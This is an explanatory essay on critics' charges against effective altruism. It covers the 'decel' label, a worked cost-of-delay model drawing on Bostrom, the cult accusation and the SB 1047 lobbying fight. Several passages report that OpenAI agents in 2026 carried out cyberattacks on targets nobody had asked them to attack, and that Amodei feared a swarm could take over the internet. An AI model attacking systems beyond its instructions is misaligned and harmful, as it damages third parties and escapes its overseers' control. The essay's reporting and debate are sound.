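The word "decel" doesn't distinguish people who want to slow AI and speed up everything else from people who oppose technical progress in general. In December 2023 The Free Press described effective altruists as people "who see technology—and AI in particular—as an existential threat to humankind". Effective altruists fear a few technologies besides AI, such as engineered viruses and nuclear weapons, but the description also covers vaccines and solar panels. Andreessen's list of enemies blurs the same distinction by grouping people who worry about extinction with people who want the whole economy to shrink.

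A writer at 404 Media called the manifesto an attack on a strawman. He described himself as "a big fan of 'technology' as an abstract concept" but expected people to call him a "decel" anyway.

The best defence of the wider usage is that AI is unlike other technologies. If it can solve problems in every field, then slowing it also slows medicine, energy and everything else, so a person who loves technology and wants AI held back is working against what they love. Slowing AI could have that effect, but this doesn't show that anyone is opposed to progress, because people may want AI slowed for safety and still want the progress it could bring.

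Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed and dislikes both camps, was more accurate. She wrote in *Effective obfuscation* that effective altruists often push for slower AI development, "though they push for developing it nonetheless". Their largest funder, for example, had given money to OpenAI.

### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic helps to separate the disagreements. The numbers below are an illustration and not an estimate of anything.

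If advanced AI would bring a benefit of b each year, delaying it by d years loses d × b. If a catastrophe would destroy everything of value, worth V in total, and the delay cuts the probability of that catastrophe by Δp, the delay saves an expected Δp × V. The delay breaks even when Δp = (d × b) / V.

Suppose b is 1 and the delay lasts one year. If V is 50, the catastrophe would destroy fifty years' worth of benefits, roughly what people alive today might hope to enjoy. The delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least 2 percentage points, say from 10 per cent to 8. If V is 1,000, because later generations count as well, a cut of 0.1 points is enough, say from 10 per cent to 9.9. Two people who agree about every technical question in AI could therefore set thresholds that differ by a factor of twenty because they choose different values for V.

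They could also disagree about whether delay lowers the risk. If researchers use the extra year to find and fix dangerous faults, Δp is positive. If they have nothing useful to do with it, Δp is zero and the delay is pure loss. If careful companies slow down and a reckless one overtakes them, Δp is negative, and a larger V makes the delay worse. A longtermist who expected this outcome would have more reason than Andreessen to oppose a pause.

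Andrew Critch, who runs an AI safety research firm, told Dodds that he thought humanity faced an extinction threat, and that many people in e/acc "either don't believe that, or think that it's okay". People who don't believe it think the risk is tiny, so a delay could reduce it only slightly. The others put a lower value on what would be lost. According to e/acc's founding text, which Citation Needed quoted, the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". One AI engineer in the movement told Dodds that the replacement of humans by machines would be evolution and not extinction. Someone who believes that would expect much of what is valuable to survive the catastrophe.

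### What effective altruists have written about the cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed delay against risk in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, years before effective altruism had a name. He argued that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed, even though he also saw a far more extreme case for haste than Andreessen's. If humanity could one day settle other galaxies, every year of delay means the loss of an enormous number of lives that people could have lived there. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction wastes all of it. Bostrom estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

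In the worked example's terms, Bostrom's V is at least a billion. This is the best evidence for Andreessen's suspicion of people who talk about existential risk. Anyone who fully accepts the reasoning can justify almost any delay for almost any gain in safety, because the deaths during the delay barely affect the calculation. But Bostrom did count the harm from delay, and he said plainly that it was huge.

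Bostrom later redid the calculation for people who are already alive and reached a very different answer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, since about 170,000 people die every day. He rejected the common comparison to Russian roulette. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left, which becomes about 1,400 if superintelligence goes well and people keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Suppose the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and launching has probability x of killing everyone. Launching then gives people a longer expected life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

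That figure depends on very long lives. If AI raised the remaining 40 years only to 60, the formula would give a limit of about 33 per cent. The figure also assumes that the alternative is never launching AI. When Bostrom allowed for waiting while safety research reduced the risk, he found that launching immediately was best if the risk started low, and that a delay, usually of less than ten years, was best if it started higher. The wait was shorter when safety progress was very fast, because the danger soon passed, or very slow, because waiting achieved so little. He often favoured moving quickly until the technology works and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he described as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He added that his results did not amount to a policy, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

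Bostrom's daily death toll also allows a rough test of the "murder" charge. At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly three-quarters of 1 per cent of the world's population. Even on the very generous assumption that advanced AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay could be expected to save as many living people as died waiting if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by three-quarters of a percentage point. Accepting this argument doesn't require caring about future generations, but it does require believing that the danger is real and that a year of work would reduce it.

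Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, disagreed with Bostrom's conclusion. In *Full speed ahead*, he called accelerationism "abhorrent" under present circumstances. He also objected on behalf of people alive today. At 58, he wrote that the race to superintelligence threatened his chances of reaching 65.

Writers on effective altruism's own forum have done similar calculations. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* calls it surprising "how easily risks on the order of a few percent" could be a rational gamble for humanity, though it describes any such estimate as very speculative. So the movement does sometimes count the harm that delay does. A fairer complaint is that longtermists choose a V so large that this harm hardly matters.

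### Progress in other fields, and Buterin's alternative

Effective altruists have also funded efforts to speed up technological progress. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy set up a $120 million fund to accelerate economic growth and scientific progress. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked for Bankman-Fried's charitable fund in 2022, argued in a 2020 paper for faster growth as a way to reduce existential risk. As Bostrom summarizes the paper, humanity is advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not rich enough to spend heavily on protection, and growth could shorten this dangerous period.

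Even people who would ban advanced AI are not against technology as such. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who come from the neighbouring rationalist community, called for a global ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence built eventually, and that they have suggested genetically engineering exceptionally intelligent people to help manage the transition.

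Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the best-known attempt to reconcile the two sides. About a week after the firing, he published *My techno-optimism*, a 10,000-word essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed with Andreessen about most technology, and titled the first section "Technology is amazing, and there are very high costs to delaying it". In the next section, he argued that AI is "fundamentally different from other tech" and deserves unusual care.

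Buterin called his own position "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. Because some inventions make it easier to attack people and others make it easier to protect them, he wanted society to push ahead with the protective ones. Typical examples are better air filtering against airborne disease and software that is harder to hack. Unchained reported that he criticized both camps for having "far too many plans to save the world" that relied on a small group using extreme power wisely.

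The essay's reception bears on the charge, because people whom accelerationists call doomers were happy to speed up a long list of inventions. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* recommended it to readers worried about catastrophe as "a thoughtful view of the technologies" most likely to keep civilization safe. But d/acc's division of technologies into defensive and offensive works worst for AI, the technology the two sides were arguing about. A system that can design a vaccine may also be able to design a virus, and one that finds flaws in software can help whoever reaches them first, attacker or defender.

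### When company leaders asked for slower development

In September 2026 the demand to slow down came from the people building AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that month, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

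Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of development, and he wanted governments to seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. He said that limiting the pace did not mean halting development.

He took the victims of delay into account. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he expected AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still wanted to slow down, because he thought an extra year or two, well used, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". With the modest V of 50 from the worked example, two years of delay would have to reduce the risk by 4 percentage points to break even.

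Amodei also conceded to the accelerationists of 2023 that calls for a pause "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, Δp was close to zero when Andreessen wrote his manifesto, and a pause at that time would have done some harm and almost no good. His view implies that the people who wanted a pause had the timing wrong, but also that Andreessen was mistaken in saying that "any" deceleration must cause a net loss of life.

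Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Elon Musk, who sells data-centre capacity to Anthropic, responded that "Dario is right", and that Sam Altman also agreed. Altman later explained that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", not stopped, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*. Critics can link Amodei to effective altruism because he once advised Open Philanthropy, but they can't easily link Altman, who had criticized the movement. When Altman was removed in November 2023, his supporters blamed decels, a label that by their definition now applied to him too.

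Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took the other side. He urged people to "run as fast as you can" on the same stage as Amodei at the Dreamforce conference, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*. He repeated this in a CBS News interview, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed "as fast as we can"*, and put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. If he is right, a delay could not reduce the risk by that date. But Huang sells the chips that faster development requires. Only weeks earlier, he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) pointed out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*.

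Other critics had largely stopped arguing that slowing down was wrong in itself. Berkowitz reported that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. David Sacks, who in 2023 had wanted founders and investors to replace OpenAI's directors, now told the companies to "go ahead and pace the frontier" if their unreleased models scared them, but to stop demanding regulation as a condition. Both complaints were about who would gain from a slowdown. In the remarks quoted by Berkowitz and by Hashim and colleagues, neither man mentioned patients who might die waiting for a cure.

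Many voters also disagreed with the accelerationists, and may never have agreed with them. Hashim and colleagues cited polling in which 60 per cent of American voters wanted AI development slowed to make it safe, even if China got ahead, although President Trump had dismissed the alarm as a "SICK conspiracy". Neither the polling nor the agreement of three chief executives, whose companies would keep their lead if everyone slowed down together, can show that a slowdown would work. But such broad support makes it implausible that wanting slower AI is a sign of hostility to technology. Andreessen's point that people will die if the cures come later still applies to Amodei's plan, which is justified only if the extra time makes AI safer.

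## The charge that effective altruism is a cult or a religion

Andreessen called people who fear AI a cult five months before OpenAI's board fired Altman. "'AI risk' has developed into a cult," wrote Andreessen (2023) in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June 2023, adding that this was obvious to everyone in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* (Guzman, 2023) covered the essay the same day. Andreessen was attacking belief in AI risk more than effective altruism itself, but he named Sam Bankman-Fried as one of the cult's wealthy donors "until recently".

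People who call a group a cult may mean that its beliefs resemble those of religions that expect the world to end soon. Others may mean that the group controls its members, which is why most people fear cults, or that its members can't be reasoned with and so shouldn't sit on a company's board. These claims need separate evidence, because a group can expect the apocalypse and still let people leave whenever they like.

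Andreessen argued mainly that effective altruism resembled a religion. He took Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a great transformation of society is coming, and added his own comments in brackets. In his version, the transformation was the arrival of AI. Believers thought that only bans on AI or airstrikes on data centres could change the outcome, and their reward would be recognition that they had been right.

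He also hinted that the group controlled its members. In the same passage he listed the Peoples Temple, Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family, groups notorious for murder or mass suicide, and said the AI-risk cult had "a full panoply of cult behaviors and beliefs". He described none of the behaviours but linked to a personal account of life around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality, two Bay Area organisations in the rationalist community. He concluded that the believers' "extreme beliefs should not determine the future of laws and society".

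### Investors and founders after the firing

Vinod Khosla's phrase "religion of 'effective altruism'", in The Information in November 2023, was a complaint about how the directors reasoned.

Eighteen months later the word "cult" appeared in the title of an All-In podcast episode, *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside* (2025), released on 31 May. David Sacks, a host of the show who was by then President Trump's adviser on AI, attacked an "EA ideology" that he said had a political agenda. His co-host Jason Calacanis put effective altruists among people with "god complexes who believe they know how the world should operate", although he allowed that they might be "the smartest kids in the room". Both men accused effective altruists of arrogance and ambition, but neither offered evidence that the movement controls its members. Sacks even accepted a mild version of the belief that Andreessen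 had called cultish, granting "some nonzero risk of AI growing into a superintelligence that's beyond our control".

By 2026 critics were also using religious language about Anthropic. The hosts of the All-In podcast titled one episode *Pope vs AI, Anthropic's Digital God, AI Job Loss Narrative Flips* (2026). That September Ben Goertzel, who has founded AI companies, wrote in his newsletter about Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had just quit Anthropic because he feared AI would kill everyone. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) described the resignation as part of a media strategy by "an organized ideological group" that Coxon had joined before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. This comes closer to claiming that the group controls its members. But Goertzel also wrote that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", and people who share a cause often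 coordinate their publicity.

### What commentators added

Commentators have used the word "cult" more freely than investors have. In the week Altman returned, Orlowski wrote in *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, for the British magazine Spiked, that it was "no overstatement to call EA a cult", and compared the movement to the QAnon conspiracy theory. As evidence, he said that some effective altruists live together, start businesses together and marry one another, but the same is true of people in many churches and university departments. He also wrote that OpenAI's board consisted of "EA enthusiasts", although only two of its six directors had documented ties to the movement. In The New World, d’Ancona (2026) applied the word to a company instead of the movement in the headline *Inside the cult of Anthropic*.

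The most sustained case comes from the philosopher Émile P. Torres. According to the biographical entry *Émile P. Torres*, Torres identified as an effective altruist and longtermist for the first decade of their career before becoming a vocal critic. In December 2025 they published a long essay, *Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult*, and they returned to the subject nine months later as Anthropic prepared to go public.

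Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, compared the movement's leaders to televangelists who preach sacrifice and live in luxury. William MacAskill told a television audience that he gave away half his income. Citing a whistleblower at one of the publicity firms, Torres says MacAskill had a budget of up to $10 million to promote his 2022 book. Torres also says he celebrated its release at a restaurant where dinner cost $438 a head, and accuses him and others of spreading a false story that Bankman-Fried lived modestly, when Bankman-Fried was flying on private jets and living in a $35 million penthouse.

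The movement's central charity bought a fifteenth-century manor house near Oxford, the "castle", for £15 million. Torres says that most effective altruists learned of the purchase only because Torres tweeted about it. The New Atlantis essay *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* calculated that the same money could have saved 3,458 lives through malaria prevention. It also cited a 2023 Time magazine report of sexual harassment and abuse in one of the movement's group houses, and said it was hard to take in such stories "and not think: cult".

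This case is stronger than any the investors made, because it describes what people did. But it is strongest as a charge of hypocrisy, and leaders can be hypocrites without having any power over their followers.

### Leaders, leaving, dissent and information

A controlling group usually has a leader whom members must obey. It makes leaving hard, punishes dissent and restricts what members can learn. Effective altruism fits some parts of this description better than others.

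Effective altruism has famous members but no one who can give the rest orders. According to Quillette, even the name was put to a vote, after MacAskill and his colleagues had spent two months on polling and debate and narrowed the options to 15. The writer Venkatesh Rao, who has known many of the movement's insiders for years and disagrees with them, points out that it has no membership card (Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*).

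The nearest thing to authority in effective altruism is money. When one foundation pays for much of a field, people who work in it have a reason not to offend that foundation, even if nobody threatens them. Holden Karnofsky admitted a related problem in 2016, while running Open Philanthropy. He wrote that close relationships among effective altruists working on the same cause brought a "greatly elevated risk that we aren't being objective", but he thought "echo chambers" were a risk worth taking for the chance of a very large success.

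People whose job, home and friends all come from the movement can lose a lot by leaving it. Group houses make this worse, since someone who reports abuse there may be complaining about a landlord or a colleague. Torres says that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, ousted them and removed their writing from its website after they turned against its outlook. If that is accurate, Torres was punished for dissenting, but this is one person's account of one organisation, and Torres went on to publish widely.

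Many other people have left without such trouble. After FTX collapsed, large numbers of people in the technology industry stopped using the label. Rao describes a common path out of the rationalist community, which overlaps with effective altruism, in which people who had "outgrown" it moved on to blogs like his. Scott Alexander put Rao's blog on a map of the online scene under the heading "postrationalist", an open acknowledgment that would be unusual in a group that punishes people for leaving.

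Some of the most damaging material about effective altruists and rationalists is on their own sites, and much of the evidence of dissent comes from critics' links to it. When Torres wrote about the manor house and about a Czech chateau bought with Bankman-Fried's money, Torres linked to discussions on the movement's forum. Forum users asked in one title why the charity had bought the house, and said in another that the chateau's owners should return it. The insider's account that Andreessen cited was on LessWrong, the rationalists' main site.

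Effective altruists also listen to outsiders. In August 2022, three months before FTX failed, the physicist Michael Nielsen and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, discussed the movement's faults on the Clearer Thinking podcast, in *Critiquing Effective Altruism* (2022). Among other things, they discussed how centralised its ideas and funding were. That December, a forum member who had watched a critical talk by the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in *Tyler Cowen on effective altruism* that they agreed with "quite a lot" of it.

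Published criticism is not always acted on, as the ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried showed. Rao's objection is subtler. He thinks effective altruists readily argue about whether a probability is 60 or 80 per cent but find it much harder to question the framework behind the numbers, including what counts as value and who is entitled to set everyone's priorities. He calls those premises "remarkably insulated". If he is right, a great deal of visible self-criticism could leave the movement's central beliefs untouched, so a busy forum is not proof of open-mindedness. That doesn't make the movement a cult, because the same is true of most political parties and academic disciplines.

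The movement does worst on information. Its central charity bought a manor house without telling most of the people who supported it, and its leaders cared a lot about their image. Torres (2022) argued in *Selling "longtermism"*, before FTX collapsed, that marketing and brand management were crucial to longtermism's spread. These are failures of candour by people in charge of charitable money. But a controlling group also limits what its members can read and whom they can talk to, and in this movement one hostile tweet was enough to start an open argument.

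The claim that effective altruism controls its members doesn't fit the movement as a whole, since most of them give money or choose careers on its advice. It may fit some of the small circles in the Bay Area where people live, work and date together.

The claim that members can't be reasoned with is about individuals, and the OpenAI board is a poor example of it. The directors refused for four days to bring Altman back, then agreed to a compromise under which Toner and McCauley left the board. Fanatics who thought the mission justified destroying the company could have held out. Outsiders could hardly debate the directors' reasons that week, but that was because the directors said only that Altman had not been candid with them and gave no examples.

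### Scott Alexander's defence

The best-known reply to that month's attacks was *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, which Scott Alexander published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in late November 2023. He began by listing accusations that contradict each other. Some people called effective altruism a "totalizing ideology" whose followers never had fun, while others called it a grift whose followers spent their time "feasting in castles".

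This is more funny than convincing, because different critics can be right about different members. Torres's comparison with televangelists combines the two complaints by describing a movement in which ordinary believers make the sacrifices and the leaders get the castle.

Alexander argued mainly from the movement's record, which he estimated at about 200,000 lives saved, mostly from malaria. He cited the Against Malaria Foundation, which gets most of its money through GiveWell and reported preventing 185,000 deaths. He also calculated that the $100 million effective altruists were giving another charity each year would save some 20,000 people, at about $5,000 per death prevented. He put the recent total at about 50,000 lives a year, compared with the 44,000 the United States would save by ending gun deaths, curing AIDS and melanoma, and preventing an attack on the scale of 9/11.

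He conceded that the movement had allied itself with a "crypto billionaire who turned out to be a scammer" and had been part of the board that fired Altman and then backed down. He thought these failures were small compared with the lives it had saved.

Effective altruism's charity is not just a front, as some suspect. Anyone can check the sums donated, and the malaria nets work whatever their donors believe about AI. But good works can't settle whether a group is a cult, since strict religious orders have run hospitals for centuries.

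The essay also contains the passage most useful to critics looking for loyalty to the group. Alexander described effective altruists as a "tiny precious cluster of people who actually care" whether others live or die. He wrote that his top hundred priorities were all about keeping the group safe and making it bigger, and that he would "grudgingly admit" its mistakes only after that.

Other effective altruists were willing to criticize the essay, even though it defended their movement. Pablo (2023) shared it, under the title *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, on the movement's forum. Two days later, a member called elifland replied that some of its arguments were weak and that it did not convincingly show the movement had been good for the world overall. The reply got many votes, and elifland later added a note that Alexander had admitted a mistake.

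### Why a religious belief can still be true

Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar, wrote scathing notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay. He sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he objected that shouting "YOU'RE IN A CULT" at people who raise the question "is not to respond to the question at all". The economist John Q made a similar point in *In defence of effective altruism* (2023), published on the blog Crooked Timber two days after Altman's return. He called "someone bad asserts p, therefore p is bad" the worst form of personal attack.

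Calling a belief "religious" describes how people hold it or where they got it, not whether it is true. A preacher who expects a flood because of a dream has no good evidence for it, but he could still be right.

Andreessen meets his own test, since he too expected a transformation of society. In the same essay he promised every child an AI tutor with "the machine version of infinite love", and said that if machines replaced all human labour the result would be a "material utopia". His later manifesto, on the website of his firm a16z, states its doctrines in sentence after sentence beginning "We believe". World of Weird Things' *marc andreessen's i have a demand speech* called him technology's "high priest". These resemblances to religion do not show that he is wrong about what AI will do for medicine.

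The comparison with religion has one legitimate use. If a few hundred people live together, fund each other and read the same blogs, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately. So outsiders should give less weight to how many effective altruists fear AI, and more to their arguments and to the views of people with no connection to the movement.

Andreessen accepted the general principle, writing that it wasn't enough to "impugn their motives" and that he would consider the arguments on their merits. He argued that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it won't come alive any more "than your toaster will". He also asked what evidence could ever prove the believers wrong, which was a fair question in 2023. One way to test the fear is to see whether AI systems do serious harm that nobody asked them to do. OpenAI's agents did so in their cyberattacks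 of 2026, although they weren't alive.

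## The charge that effective altruists run a funded campaign to regulate AI

In November 2023 the critics complained about two directors of one company. By September 2026 they were accusing a network of billionaires, nonprofits and former officials of frightening the public so that governments would regulate AI. They had also become more suspicious of effective altruists' motives. In 2024 one of the leading investors opposing a California AI safety bill accepted that effective altruists really feared AI, but objected to their money and their confidence. In 2026 some investors said the alarm was manufactured.

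Critics could point to a real network. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, AI specialists whose salaries it paid while they worked on policy. Horizon fellows took posts in the Defense Department, the State Department and two congressional committees that help write the rules for AI.

### The fight over California's SB 1047

SB 1047 set investors against this network. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in 2024. It covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more computing power than any known model. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) explained that developers of these models would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, meaning at least $500 million in damage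 or mass casualties, and be able to shut it down in an emergency. They would also have faced yearly audits and had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

Someone posted a list of organisations with effective altruist ties that supported California's AI bill SB-1047, including some that Jaan Tallinn had funded. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, replied, "EA just doing EA things." Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders had signed a letter warning that the bill's vague wording could "kill California tech" (The Markup, 2024). Tan also told AI companies that their customers were watching "how decelerationist your policy people make you". The blog post *E/acc Cancel Culture?*, on From the New World, endorsed his warning and listed suitable targets for boycotts or ostracism,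 including Anthropic, Wiener, Open Philanthropy and Dustin Moskovitz.

Martin Casado, who leads much of Andreessen Horowitz's AI investing, said more about effective altruism than Tan did. In August 2024 he discussed the bill on Aarthi and Sriram's podcast episode *SB 1047 passes the CA house*. The co-host Sriram Krishnan was his colleague at the firm and later became a White House adviser on AI. When asked who was paying for the push to regulate, Casado described an alliance of "Baptists and bootleggers". The phrase comes from the history of American alcohol laws. Baptists supported bans on Sunday sales because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers supported them because they brought in customers.

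Casado's Baptists were people who feared that AI would destroy humanity. He traced their belief to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He said he loved the book, but he thought they had mistaken a philosopher's thought experiment for a description of real systems. He said they had a "pretty large funding apparatus" behind them, and named Moskovitz, Tallinn, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and, to some extent, Reid Hoffman. "I think they really believe," he said, adding that they were connected to effective altruism and thought they knew better than everyone else. Schmidt and Hoffman are not usually counted as effective altruists, so even by Casado's account some of the money came from outside the movement.

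Most of the investors' case against SB 1047 didn't depend on effective altruism. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), Casado's colleague Anjney Midha never mentioned it. He called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to burden their rivals, and said the safety concerns were "largely science fiction". Casado wanted evidence of what he called marginal risk, the harm that AI makes possible beyond what people could already do with ordinary software and a network. He said the early internet had met that standard because the Morris worm had disabled real computers, but he thought AI had not met it by 2024. This was a serious argument at the time, but it became harder to make after OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks in 2026.

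The policy commentator Dean Ball gave the fullest account of the network in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's official sponsors, had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy by the time Wiener turned to it. Ball thought the centre had drafted the bill "in all but name". He also pointed out that Hendrycks had co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services if the bill became law. After the website Pirate Wires reported on Hendrycks's stake in the startup, he announced that he would give it up.

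Ball also looked for influence in Wiener's housing work. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that want more homes built, including $500,000 to a sponsor of one of Wiener's housing bills. This is weak evidence, because a donor can share two causes with a politician without having influenced his views on either. Ball was more persuasive about how the movement gained its influence. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators wanted to do something about AI but didn't know what. Ball wrote that they listened to groups that effective altruists had funded because "they were the only ones who showed up".

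Other people supported SB 1047 for their own reasons. Its sponsors also included the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrote a letter backing the bill, and according to Astral Codex Ten, the union sounded mainly worried about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs. But another supporter, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, is married to former OpenAI board member Tasha McCauley, and the same blog calls him a long-time effective altruist. Elon Musk also supported the bill.

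Most of the large AI companies that were supposed to benefit from regulatory capture opposed the bill, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic asked Wiener to weaken it, and after he made changes, said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Lovely accused Andreessen Horowitz of lying when it told the public that developers would have to certify that their models could not cause harm, because the bill stated that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. He also noted that the firm, which presented itself as the defender of "little tech", had invested in OpenAI, and that Marc Andreessen sat on Facebook's board.

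Each side claimed to speak for the public. Casado wrote of a "massive public outcry" against SB 1047, while Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute warned people not to confuse investors' interests with their own, Semafor reported. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called the veto a setback for "oversight of massive corporations".

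"I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," Casado told Brice (2024) that December in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*. He said that investors should not lead the discussion of regulation, but that in this case he had been "actually driving the conversation". Effective altruists had paid for much of the expertise behind the bill but lost to better-connected opponents.

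### David Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the same kind of accusation in October 2025, when he wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay on the dangers of AI by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company and its head of policy.

A safety rule can help a large company even if the company has to obey it. Suppose compliance costs every company $5 million a year. That is 0.5% of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI, but 25% of the budget of a startup that spends $20 million. If the cost makes the startup give up, the large company has one fewer competitor.

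Lawmakers can prevent this by exempting small companies, as Wiener tried to do. Midha replied that thresholds go out of date because computing gets cheaper. That is a good objection to a threshold set in computing operations, since more companies can afford to cross it each year, but not to one set in dollars, and SB 1047 as amended used both. Casado replied more convincingly that $100 million was no longer a large sum in AI and that startups he worked with would soon spend that much on training a model.

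Anthropic's conduct in 2024 fits Sacks's theory only in part. A company trying to frighten lawmakers into strict rules would have welcomed SB 1047. But in June Dario Amodei said such regulation was premature, and that the industry should first agree on a "responsible scaling policy", a company's own plan for adding safeguards as its models improve. Anthropic also asked Wiener to drop most of the enforcement that would apply before any harm had happened, and to rely on liability afterwards. A suspicious reader could answer that Anthropic already had such a policy, so rules modelled on it would cost Anthropic little and its rivals more. Clark had told Vox in 2023 that corporate incentives were "horrendously warped, including ours". But this motive doesn't prove that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture, because a company that sincerely thought its own precautions were the right ones would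 also favour such rules.

In November 2025 Sacks widened the accusation from one company to what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who had mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of AI or a halt to its most advanced forms. She traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, and calculated that these donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that she called the result "top down" and not a grassroots movement.

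Sacks said this "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. He cited polling in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticize a technology that their government promotes. The public's fears also differed from the donors', which makes it less likely that the donors created them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people feared cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not extinction.

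Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it wanted AI's benefits and supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on its risks. Adelstein thought the groups Weiss-Blatt had mapped, which ranged from university laboratories to blogs, were "more fragmented and less sinister" than she and Sacks believed. Groups can share a funder and a vocabulary without coordinating, but these ties make them less independent of one another than one would expect from their number.

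By March 2026 Sacks had extended the charge to former officials. He responded to an old video of Andreessen calling the Biden administration's approach to AI "absolutely horrifying", and asked his followers to guess where its AI staff had gone to work. "Anthropic," he wrote, in a post that drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). Officials who join a company they dealt with in government deserve scrutiny, but their moves can't show that Anthropic dictated policy to them while they were in office.

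### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge quantities of text. That evening he wrote seven posts on X, saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". By 13 September the thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as the one Jan Leike wrote when he left OpenAI, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). The audience was clearly very large, although a view on X means only that the post appeared on someone's screen.

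Some of Anthropic's senior staff publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Amodei, who was himself calling for slower development, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

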